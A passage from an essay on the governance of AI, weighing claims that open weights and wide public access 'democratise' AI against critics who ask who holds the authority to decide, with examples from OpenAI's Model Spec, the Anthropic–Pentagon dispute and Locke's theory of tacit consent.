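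The signatories argued that open weights let customers avoid depending on a single supplier, keep control of their data and adapt a model to their needs. They said competition among many developers would spread the gains from AI beyond "a few hands". They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because attackers can breach a closed model and outsiders may be unable to tell when it has gone wrong.

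Many of the signatories stood to gain. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why the letter is mostly about businesses and other organisations as customers, and about American leadership. Signing did not commit OpenAI to much. It had released two open-weight models in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but Wheatley noted in August that its most powerful models were still closed.

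Open weights also spread some kinds of power more than others. Someone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model, but cannot train its successor without far greater resources. The signatories implicitly recognised this when they asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. If a developer stops publishing weights, people keep the models they have, but those models fall behind as closed ones improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. That gap is small enough to make today's open models a serious alternative, but it will stay small only if someone keeps paying to train new models and publishes their weights.

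### "Some bad things"

Developers cannot take back open weights once they release them, which protects users from the developer but also prevents anyone from recalling a dangerous model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these releases irreversible, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an "irreversibility dilemma". If a company finds a serious flaw in a model it has published, it can issue a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

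*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that malicious users can also easily get round the safeguards on an open-weight model. Someone could download a model, remove its refusals and use it to run telephone scams. The victim might be a pensioner who has never used AI and was not consulted about the model's release. Individual choice avoided the problem of legitimacy because each decision affected only the person who made it, which is no longer true here.

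The industry letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models to find and fix weaknesses. This argument is reasonable for a company with a good security team, but weaker for the pensioner or for a small clinic that has no one to install the fixes.

According to *Open Technical Problems*, it is unclear how much open weights add to the risk that closed models already pose. The paper describes some models that might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed, and others that might pose major risks however they were released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. That would keep many models open, but somebody would have to judge the evidence before each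 release, which would make release a central decision again.

Altman accepts that wide access to AI will do some harm. In October 2026 he told Politico that people should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and the agency it gives them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported that he would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. But he made an exception for the most serious dangers, including humans seriously losing control to AI.

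Societies make a similar trade-off when they allow cars, knowing that some people will be killed, including pedestrians who never drive. Altman told Politico that it would be completely unacceptable for a single laboratory to hold the technology and share out the gains. There are many arrangements between that and his own position, which would be hard to reject if that were the only alternative. A spokesperson for Anthropic answered that the rules the company proposes would apply only to the most advanced models.

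With cars, though, legislatures decide how much danger the public must put up with, and courts decide who pays for the injuries. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody had elected Altman to make the equivalent choice for AI, and that most people would refuse it. The polls Austin cites only partly support the second claim. In one, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. These results show strong support for safeguards, but the pollsters did not ask how many scams people would tolerate in return for more freedom to use AI, and someone could want independent standards and still accept Altman's bargain.

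His limit also requires a decision that dispersal was supposed to make unnecessary. To refuse the worst risks, someone has to decide which risks those are and stop people from taking them, and users cannot do that by choosing a different chatbot.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, expect highly capable AI to remain widely available. They therefore want defences in addition to making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment) and keeping models out of the wrong hands. They regard resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central.

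A bank that calls its customers before it releases a large transfer is resilient in this sense. The call protects them whether the scammer used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all, and it doesn't require restricting anyone else's access to AI. Resilience therefore fits well with the case for dispersal. But Kapoor and colleagues are predicting that capable models will be widely available, not arguing that developers should release them, and they do not expect individuals to cope alone. They see established institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. A bank may not make the calls until a regulator requires it to, and a legislature or a court will have to decide who bears the loss when a scam succeeds.

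## The critique: access does not settle who decides or on what authority

Critics start from the point that someone has to decide whether to make AI widely available. When Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, he defended publishing its models by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues observe that Mostaque argued for spreading control but did not say who should make such a high-stakes decision or how. In practice, Stability AI, which was also unelected, made the decision.

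### Why governance comes first

Seger and colleagues argue that wider access to AI has no value in itself. Whether it is good depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect, and they disagree about how to weigh the benefits against the dangers, so someone has to decide. If the affected people decide through a fair process, they may choose limits, as societies have with some medicines, nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous materials. A developer that calls a release "democratising" assumes that such a process would have favoured the release. Seger and colleagues therefore treat democratic governance as the word's primary meaning, and hold that its other uses get their moral appeal from this one.

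Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and four other philosophers and political theorists give another example in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* In the 1950s, American parents could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a science kit containing real uranium. Few people now think that democracy suffered when shops stopped selling it. Acosta-Navas and colleagues add that a company cannot avoid the problem by promising to spread AI's benefits instead of AI itself. It would still have to say what counts as a benefit and who should get it first, and people disagree about that too.

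The argument establishes less than it may seem to. Voters could also choose to close newspapers, but a free press does not become worthless when a majority turns against it. People may have a right to some kinds of access, such as access to information, and a democracy may need those rights to work. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that constitutional democracies use entrenched rights to check the tyranny of the majority. So governance comes first only in a narrower sense. When access conflicts with other things people care about, someone has to settle the conflict, and a developer does not gain the right to settle it by favouring access. Even if people had a constitutional right to use AI, a court or legislature would have to decide how far it extended.

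### Lazar's three questions about power

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, explains what is missing when a company defends its decisions by their results. On his account, one person has power over another if they can substantially affect that person's prospects, options or beliefs. AI companies have this power over their users, for example when a model takes away an option by refusing a request. Companies describe such refusals as aligning the model with human values. Lazar thinks this is partly true, but says the companies are also using the model to govern its users.

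Lazar asks three questions about anyone who holds power: what they use it for, how they exercise it, and what right they have to hold it. The first is about ends, such as preventing fraud. The second is about procedure. People who govern should treat like cases alike, explain their decisions, let those affected contest them, and face review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. The third is about the right to decide at all, which Lazar calls authority, though he notes that most political philosophers call it legitimacy.

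Suppose a company governs its chatbot's users kindly and well. The users benefit, but only for as long as the company chooses to keep governing that way. Binding procedures would protect them if it changed its mind, and would give them some power over the company. But if the company chose the goals, wrote the procedures and appointed the people who apply them, its users would still have had no part in making the arrangement they live under. Lazar concludes that the right to govern must come from the community being governed, through democratic procedures.

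Lazar's example in *Lecture I* (2024) is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He considers the board's rulings mostly reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because it exists by Facebook's decision. Someone who bases legitimacy on results might ask what is missing if the board rules fairly and well. Lazar answers that people have an interest in running their common affairs, which good government by somebody else does not satisfy. He says he can't defend this view at length in the lecture, and a reader who does not share it has little reason to treat his third question as separate.

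A case from the COVID-19 pandemic makes this view easier to accept. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would record who had been near an infected person. To work well on most phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had designed, and the two companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not feed information to human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance between privacy and contact tracing, but he finds it very hard to believe that the companies, rather than the health authorities of liberal democracies, had the authority to decide. The example is persuasive for those democracies, but someone living under a government that used health data to find dissidents might have been glad that Apple and Google decided.

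At TED, Chris Anderson asked Altman about his moral authority, which is a question of the third kind. Altman replied by citing OpenAI's record, which answers a question of the first kind. Unless good results give a company the right to decide, his reply does not answer Anderson's question.

Lazar uses an imaginary online city called Pre-Emptopolis to show that software can govern people without requiring their obedience. A developer might otherwise object that talk of governing is overblown because nobody has to obey a chatbot. People spend most of their time in this city, and its software makes every forbidden act impossible. Any attempt to steal fails, for example, so the city needs no police or punishment. Its residents could still reasonably ask what gives the designers the right to choose which acts to rule out.

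The question of authority is more pressing for some products than for others. Lazar allows that people who act within their own proper domain may do as they like, which covers a restaurant changing its menu. But he says that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them. This principle sets no exact threshold. How often a chatbot uses exclamation marks presumably falls below it. Rules for AI agents that can move money or delete other people's files much more plausibly fall above it.

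In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal describe two ways a body can gain democratic authority. People can authorise it directly, as European voters do when they elect the European Parliament, or a body with such a mandate can delegate some of its authority. States have delegated authority to private organisations before, as in the Geneva Conventions, under which the International Committee of the Red Cross monitors whether governments follow the laws of war. Nobody has delegated such authority to AI companies. In Erman and Furendal's terms, these companies can be "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as openness and accountability, but they are not "democratic agents", which decide on other people's behalf because those people authorised them. By this test, OpenAI supports democracy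 when it publishes the rules in its Model Spec, but it still has no democratic mandate to write them.

If everyone affected by AI should have an equal say, the electorate is most of the world. Erman and Furendal, themselves critics, admit that this ideal seems out of reach at the global level. Every available decision-maker may therefore fail the critics' standard. The standard is more useful for comparing decision-makers, since an elected legislature can fall well short of it and still come closer than a company's policy team.

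### Accountability and being heard

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, written that month, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas took no position on whether the board was right. They argued that it lost because it was accountable to nobody and therefore lacked legitimacy. They saw a duty to give reasons as the most basic kind of accountability, and the four board members had said little more than that Altman had not been candid with them.

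The episode is weaker evidence for this than Landemore and Tasioulas suggest. Cohen and Suzor agree that the board failed to give clear and persuasive reasons, but they also report that investors pressed for Altman's return and that staff threatened to resign. A board with excellent reasons might have lost to the same pressure. The reversal does show that the people charged with protecting the public interest could not enforce their decision, and that those who overturned it had no public mandate either. A duty to give reasons makes arbitrary decisions harder, but a company can explain its decisions fully and still answer to no one who could overrule them.

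Many arguments for democratising AI are based on the claim that it would make AI systems better. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, think this makes the case for democracy too fragile, because the reason for a public process would disappear if a committee of experts turned out to produce safer and fairer AI. They prefer an argument about how people stand in relation to one another, and they build it from two sources.

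The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote in 1990 that people live under domination when others can set the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation", meaning that they have no similar control over those others. A landlord who can change the locks at will dominates the tenant even without ever doing it. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people see and do, and that these people have no similar control over the companies. They admit it is unclear how much influence a system must have before Young's definition applies.

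The other source is Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie's work on procedural justice in the courts. People judge the fairness of a hearing partly by whether they had a chance to speak ("voice") and whether the judge seemed willing to consider their needs ("benevolence"). Both matter even to people who lose, because they take respectful treatment by an authority as a sign that they count as members of the community.

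In a 2019 experiment that Wielinga and Buijsman describe, Lee and others tested something similar with an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer when it was explained to them, but they did when they could try out other divisions, discuss them with the group and overrule the algorithm, even though 80% of the groups kept its original division. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that voice and benevolence matter, but they concede that people may have accepted the result because they experimented and found no better division. The experiment measured whether people *felt* fairly treated, so it is evidence about perceived legitimacy, and the claim that people are owed a say has to rest on Young's argument.

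Both sources imply that the people a system affects, especially those from disadvantaged groups, should have representatives in decisions about it, and that decision-makers must give real weight to what they say. A button for rating a chatbot's answers gives users some voice, but it gives none to people who are affected by the chatbot without using it, and it does not show that the company considered a complaint.

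Wielinga and Buijsman do not think general legislation is enough to meet these demands. They imagine a law that permits AI systems to generate text only if they mark it as machine-made. Passing that law would not mean that voters had agreed to let employers replace translators with AI, and the translators would still have no say. A defender of parliaments could answer that a legislature that leaves the choice to employers has also made a decision, which it can revisit.

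Participation can be unfair. Wielinga and Buijsman warn of epistemic exploitation, in which an organisation uses disadvantaged people's knowledge for its own benefit and gives them little in return. They suggest paying participants and involving them more in governing a system than in designing it. The warning also applies to learning by release. When users find and report a model's faults without pay, the developer gets a better product, but the users may gain no influence over what the developer does next.

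Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, applied a similar criticism to whole countries in an interview published before the New Delhi summit where Altman spoke. Discussions of democratisation there focused on access to compute, the chips and servers that run AI. In *Democratization*, Tang (2026) calls fair access to compute necessary but, on its own, "still a form of digital colonialism". A country might own powerful servers while people in Silicon Valley or Beijing controlled the model and the rules it followed. Tang thinks this could be even worse than having no servers, because local machines let the distant owner collect data in real time while the country appears to be in charge.

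Tang wants countries to be able to measure the harm that a foreign model does and to keep it out of schools and workplaces until the harm stops. Open weights would partly allow this, since a country could alter its copy. Tang's example of shared control is Taiwan's response to fraudulent advertisements that used faked images of people. Citizens deliberated in an online assembly in March, the government published draft laws in May, and the laws had passed by July. Tang says that such advertisements have since vanished from social media in Taiwan. That is a strong claim from a longtime advocate of the method, but the example is instructive even if a few advertisements survived, because citizens judged what to forbid and the legislature made their judgement binding on companies that would otherwise have set their own rules.

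### Who has power over one rule change

The October change to the Model Spec, which let users override the rule about side effects, is a convenient test of these ideas. Suppose four people in the United States dislike the change: a ChatGPT user, an ordinary shareholder in a company like OpenAI, an official at a consumer regulator, and a voter who has never opened a chatbot. The table compares what each could formally do about it.

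| Can they ... | User | Shareholder | Regulator | Voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| propose a different rule? | Yes, in feedback that staff may ignore | Yes, and a large stake gets more attention | Yes, and can insist if a statute allows it | Only by asking a legislator to act |
| see the reasons? | Those the company publishes | The same, and perhaps more in private with a large stake | Yes, where an investigation can demand documents | Those that the company or public bodies publish |
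| vote on the change? | No | No, but can usually vote on directors | No | No, but can vote for legislators |
| veto it? | No | Not without control of the board | Only if a statute says so | No, but a legislature could forbid it |
| appeal against it? | At most, over their own case | In court, if directors broke their duties | In court, if the company broke the law | In court, if it unlawfully harmed them |
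| remove the decision-maker? | No | Directors, with enough votes | Rarely | Legislators, but nobody at the company |

Access adds almost nothing here. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for four years has no more formal power over the rule than someone who signed up this morning. A new OpenAI employee has a clearer way to change it than either of them, because anyone at the company can propose an amendment. Cohen and Suzor found that procedures for challenging AI systems mostly handle individual complaints about particular outcomes and do little to help people act together. Lawsuits are difficult too, because the person suing usually has to show a concrete injury and prove that the company broke a law. Groups sometimes win changes through publicity or personal contacts, but companies listen more to groups that bring in money.

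Of the four, only the shareholder can help remove the company's leaders, though not always in practice. According to Cohen and Suzor, several leading AI companies give their founders or executives special powers to defeat a vote by ordinary shareholders. At Uber, Travis Kalanick had super-voting shares, three board seats and the chief executive's job for eight years, and the board diluted this control only after a run of scandals in 2017. Stronger shareholder rights would make executives more accountable, but to people whose votes depend on how many shares they own, and many of the people the side-effects rule protects own none.

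A regulator could have the most direct power, but only if a statute grants it, and Congress has not given any agency the job of approving changes to the Model Spec. Officials can exert pressure in other ways. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into several AI companies. Days later, as Austin recounts, President Trump appointed the commission's chairman to a task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. Austin objects that the administration's approach was not based on legislation or a public vote. A regulator that acts on its own preferences, or on a president's, raises Lazar's third question as much as a company does.

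Voters have no direct power over the rule, but they choose the legislators who could forbid the change, create a regulator or rewrite company law, so the other three hold their powers on terms that voters can alter. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, grant that public bodies can become corrupt, but say they "at least offer electoral means of public control". A voter doesn't need to be a customer to have this power, whereas a user in Nairobi has full access to ChatGPT but no vote in the country whose laws most directly govern OpenAI.

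### How far the developers' replies succeed

The heads of the leading companies concede much of this. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei of Anthropic in a television interview who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, and that this was one reason he favours regulation. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Altman then called for democratic decisions in his April principles.

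These concessions refute the charge that the companies believe access is enough, but they do not supply the missing authority. Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and promises to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. That partly meets the duty to give reasons that Landemore and Tasioulas want, and it partly answers Lazar's question about procedure. But people can scrutinise a decision without being able to change it, and Altman does not say which decisions should be democratic. Six months later, OpenAI weakened the side-effects rule through its usual internal process.

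A second reply is that no better institution yet exists. Someone has to decide today how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager, and no elected body is ready to write that rule and keep revising it. Landemore accepts a version of this reply, despite her criticism of OpenAI's board. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from August 2026, she says AI companies may now be better placed than heads of government to run a worldwide consultation, because no public body is in two-way contact with so many people. She thinks the result would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them rather than discarding them.

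Lazar accepts that unaccountable power is sometimes the only way to achieve something important enough to override the objections to it, though he expects such emergencies to be rare. But an emergency only justifies holding power as a caretaker. Unlike an owner, a caretaker should avoid irreversible decisions, hand over power when a better-qualified body appears, and do nothing to delay that body's arrival. AI companies have a mixed record on the last of these duties. Amodei asks for regulation, and OpenAI supports several state laws. However, Erman and Furendal cite reporting that OpenAI lobbied lawmakers during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and The Decoder asked how Altman's call for democratic decisions fits with the millions that AI laboratories spend on political campaign groups. Lobbying is legal, and companies often know things that legislators need to hear. Still,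 the lack of alternatives to a company's rule is a weaker justification for that rule if the company helps to shape or weaken those alternatives.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the brokers' body, and that no comparable agency will oversee the new authority. The authority may well improve safety, but the companies themselves would give it its mandate, much as Facebook did with its Oversight Board.

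The third reply is that experience of AI will inform any later vote. This is the weak claim, and the critics can accept it. Cohen and Suzor themselves say that the release of ChatGPT and its rivals showed people how such models behave, which set off debates about how they *should* behave.

But people who vote after a wide release have different options from those they would have had before it. By then, businesses have built the system into their work, users have come to rely on it, and a developer may have published weights that it cannot recall. Erman and Furendal complain that debates about AI regulation tend to focus on how to carry out an agenda and overlook who set it. Asking the public in 2026 how to live safely with AI agents is useful, but the public never had the chance to decide whether to release them. The reply would meet more of the critique if OpenAI said which decisions it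 was leaving open for a public vote and committed to abide by the result.

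## The case for leaving the decisions to elected governments and their agencies

Most critics of the developers want the public to take a more direct part in decisions about AI. Someone could accept their criticism of the companies and still reject this remedy, because democracies already have legislatures, courts and agencies that make binding rules. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich takes roughly this position in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He raises five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

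### Five objections to wider participation

Himmelreich denies that AI needs democratic approval in its own right. On his account, people can demand that a system be legitimate when it coerces them, affects their lives pervasively or organises cooperation among them. Unlike a state, which does all three, an AI model does none of them on its own. If a model helps a tax office or an insurer do any of them, the tax office or insurer has to justify itself.

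Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks pervasively affect people's lives and could not exist without their algorithms. They add that the software governments use to look for benefit fraud is also coercive. Himmelreich could answer that it is the welfare agency that coerces people, and that voters can already hold the agency to account. That answer is weaker when the institution is a company. If OpenAI affects its users as pervasively as a search engine does, his own test requires a justification of OpenAI's power, even if ChatGPT needs no separate justification.

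Himmelreich argues that wider participation would also be redundant because it overlaps with existing democratic institutions. He separates coarse-grained decisions, such as the standards a product must meet, from fine-grained ones, such as which data to train a model on. He thinks democratic institutions should control the coarse-grained decisions and leave the rest to experts, developers and entrepreneurs. Similarly, legislatures require crash tests for cars but let engineers design the bumpers.

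Existing institutions do not always make the decisions this argument assigns to them. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants introduced algorithms on their own initiative, without a decision by the elected council. The two kinds of decision are also hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI's change to the side-effects rule was a small amendment to a long technical document, but it determined whether users could switch off a protection for other people.

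Another objection is that taking part in decisions requires time and money, which the people with most to fear from AI often lack. As Himmelreich puts it, marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organise effectively, so a process meant to help them may give more influence to people who are already well off. Some writers who want AI to be democratically legitimate share this worry. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* warns that more participation could be too costly and place a heavy burden on citizens, and it recommends indirect democratic oversight instead.

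Paying participants would help, but Wielinga and Buijsman accept that it would not always be enough. Many people who depend on unemployment benefits cannot work and may be unable to sit on a panel either, so someone else would have to represent them. Asking fewer people to take part would also reduce the burden. The philosopher Ting-an Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, discusses mini-publics, groups of randomly selected people who learn about an issue and deliberate on it. In 2019 Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two of them to consider how far AI systems should sacrifice accuracy to be easier to explain. A few dozen people can do this, so not every patient has to take part.

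Himmelreich also calls the demand for participation morally myopic, and says that it creates popular oversights and moral problems of its own. In a hypothetical case, a panel judging a hiring algorithm might consider only whether its scores are fair to applicants and overlook the workers abroad who labelled its training data.

The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, answers a broader version of this worry, that democracies are slow, easily misled and inclined to ignore experts. Zimmermann grants that these faults are real but thinks control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse, and proposes repairing the institutions that inform the public, such as newsrooms that can afford to investigate. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions but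 allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks. The comparison with corporate boards is a good reply to someone who would leave AI to the companies, but a weaker one to Himmelreich, who wants to leave it to public institutions.

His last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. When hiring software discriminates against women, the obvious remedy is to stop the discrimination, and giving more people a vote may not do that. A majority can be indifferent to a minority's complaint or even share the bias in the software.

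Lin replies that this argument relies on two thin ideas of democracy, which equate it with either competitive elections or the fair adding up of people's preferences. Deliberation might do better, because participants have to hear one another's reasons, and Lin cites studies in which it helped people overcome their biases. Lin also asks who would choose the questions for a mini-public, and whether governments and companies would follow its advice when it was inconvenient. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that democracy may not be the best way to prevent discrimination, but their case for giving people a say does not depend on democracy's results.

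The objection about injustice also applies to the institutions Himmelreich favours, since legislatures decide by majority too. That objection is a good argument for anti-discrimination law and independent courts, whichever body makes the other decisions. The objections about cost and redundancy are stronger arguments against mass participation, especially where a competent agency already exists.

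Himmelreich concludes that societies should democratise AI by improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government. This leaves room for some public participation. Lin describes, for example, a San Francisco ordinance, made by an elected body, that banned the police from using facial recognition and allowed decisions about surveillance technology only after "meaningful public input".

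*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that rule by experts could amount to domination even if its results were good. This objection applies less to an agency's experts than to a company's, because the legislature that gave the agency its powers can overrule it or take those powers back.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense raised the question of how far a company should defer to an elected government. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

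Amodei refused to drop the two limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and soon afterwards Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, MeriTalk reported. No American company had been treated this way before, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?* Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. The government replied that the label was lawful and based on national security.

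The courts disagreed. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label during the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The California order still blocked a wider government ban on Anthropic's technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At a hearing in Washington on 19 May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's declaration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In late August a judge blocked the blacklist. Axios expected the government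 to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under a different statute in the Washington court.

The administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei had explained his position in a public statement in February, arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He added that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. If he is right, "all lawful purposes" would permit some uses that no legislature considered.

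Altman, whose company had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, made the general case for deferring to government. He told an investment conference in March that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", Gizmodo reported. He thought it would be bad for society if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked whoever was in charge. In April he wrote that the "democratic process" should remain more powerful than companies, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

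Altman's two formulas have different implications because the government is whoever currently holds office, while the democratic process also includes Congress, the courts and the next election, which can all restrain those officeholders. Someone who believes that the democratic process should outrank companies can consistently support Anthropic's lawsuits, because Anthropic was asking the courts to decide whether officials had obeyed the law.

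An elected government has a far better claim than Anthropic to decide how its armed forces fight. But a supplier that refuses a contract does not make that decision for the government, which can still buy elsewhere. This argument is weaker when only a few companies can make the product. If every leading developer imposed the same two limits, the companies would in effect be setting military policy, and the administration's complaint would be stronger. Even then, the government's right to set military policy would not automatically include a right to punish a supplier for its terms. Whether it may do so depends on what the statutes allow.

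### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Amodei has said that he is uncomfortable with a few company leaders making decisions of this kind, and Anthropic has spent money to change that. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety and regulation. The group opposes political groups that OpenAI's investors back.

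In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined the laws he wants. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

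These rules would let public officials decide whether a training run is too dangerous to go ahead, a decision developers now make. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry would bend regulation to its own interests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation in 2025, when Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used its model. According to Rogelberg, LeCun said people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring the public with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models.

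The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford inspections that would ruin a small one. But a power to block training would also bind Anthropic, and limiting the rules to the most advanced models would spare most small developers. The dispute with the Pentagon suggests a different danger, that officials willing to blacklist a company over its terms of use could also threaten to block its next model unless it changed them. A law that created this power would therefore need to define what counts as a risk, require officials to give reasons and let developers appeal to a court.

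### What an election confers

Voters choose someone to make decisions for everyone, including people who voted for another candidate or did not vote, and they know that many of the questions will arise only later. People subscribed to Claude to get help with tasks such as spreadsheets, and none of them was choosing Amodei to decide how the American government may use AI for surveillance. OpenAI has several times as many weekly users as the United States has voters, but it has never asked them to choose who should govern AI.

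Each voter also counts equally, whether or not they use AI. Elected officials hold their authority only for a limited term. A president has to leave office or seek the voters' approval again, while a company can keep its users for decades without ever asking them to approve the people who make its decisions.

This authority belongs to an office and is limited by the law that defines that office. Hegseth was chosen by a president rather than elected, and his power to label a supplier a security risk comes from statutes that Congress passed. Winning an election does not entitle a government to do everything its officials think wise, which is why courts could hear Anthropic's complaint.

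### Where electoral authority runs out

Officials often make decisions about AI that no legislature has considered. Zimmermann describes how several German states adopted police software from the American company Palantir under bland names, such as HessenData and VeRA, that obscure its origin. Although those states have elected governments, Zimmermann thinks citizens have had too little informed debate about whether they want a foreign company in their security infrastructure. Voters cannot reward or punish a decision they have not heard about. An agency has a stronger claim to speak for the public when it acts within a clear statute and publishes what it buys.

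Legislators may also understand too little of what they regulate. Lin notes that AI develops quickly and that lawmakers often lack expertise. Lin also cites research showing that American policy tends to favour industry and the richest people over the middle and working classes. These problems reinforce each other, because officials who cannot judge a model have to ask the company that made it. Amodei proposes inspectors with access to the laboratories, which would reduce this dependence if the government paid them and they did not expect to work for the companies later.

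Developers who call for democratic control also try to influence it. Platformer points out that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harms if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

Even a well-informed legislature answers only to its own voters, while OpenAI operates in all but seven countries. Gizmodo asks which of those countries' governments should be more powerful than the company. This question arose in Canada when officials learned that OpenAI's systems had flagged a mass shooter before the attack and that the company had not told the authorities. The officials met OpenAI's executives, and the company promised new procedures. Another government might find those procedures too intrusive, just as countries disagree about swastikas, which Germany bans and others allow.

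A country can often settle such conflicts by making rules for services on its own territory, but it cannot regulate how another country's army or intelligence agencies use AI. The limit Anthropic defended against the Pentagon covers mass surveillance of Americans, so it would not protect a shopkeeper in Karachi, who also cannot vote in American elections.

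## Whether using an AI system counts as consent to how it is governed

A shopkeeper in Karachi cannot vote in American elections but may well use ChatGPT. If using it counted as consent to OpenAI's rules, the company's authority over its users would cross borders more easily than any legislature's. OpenAI's published case for wide release does not rely on this argument, but it is the most direct defence of the strong claim that public access makes decisions about AI governance legitimate, because it bases a company's right to decide on people's use of AI. Philosophers have debated a similar argument for government authority for more than three centuries.

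### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that nobody is subject to a government without their own consent. Few people swear allegiance, so Locke had to explain why everyone else must obey the law. He argued that they give tacit consent, which is inferred from what they do. He wrote that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents to its laws, whether by owning land, taking a room for a week or just travelling on the highway.

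Locke thought the duty to obey that comes from tacit consent "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so people who sell their land and leave owe nothing more. He also thought that only express agreement makes someone a member of a society. He compared foreigners living under a country's laws to someone who stays with a family for a while and follows the rules of the house. On this view, ChatGPT users have to follow OpenAI's rules while they use it but, like guests, have no part in making them.

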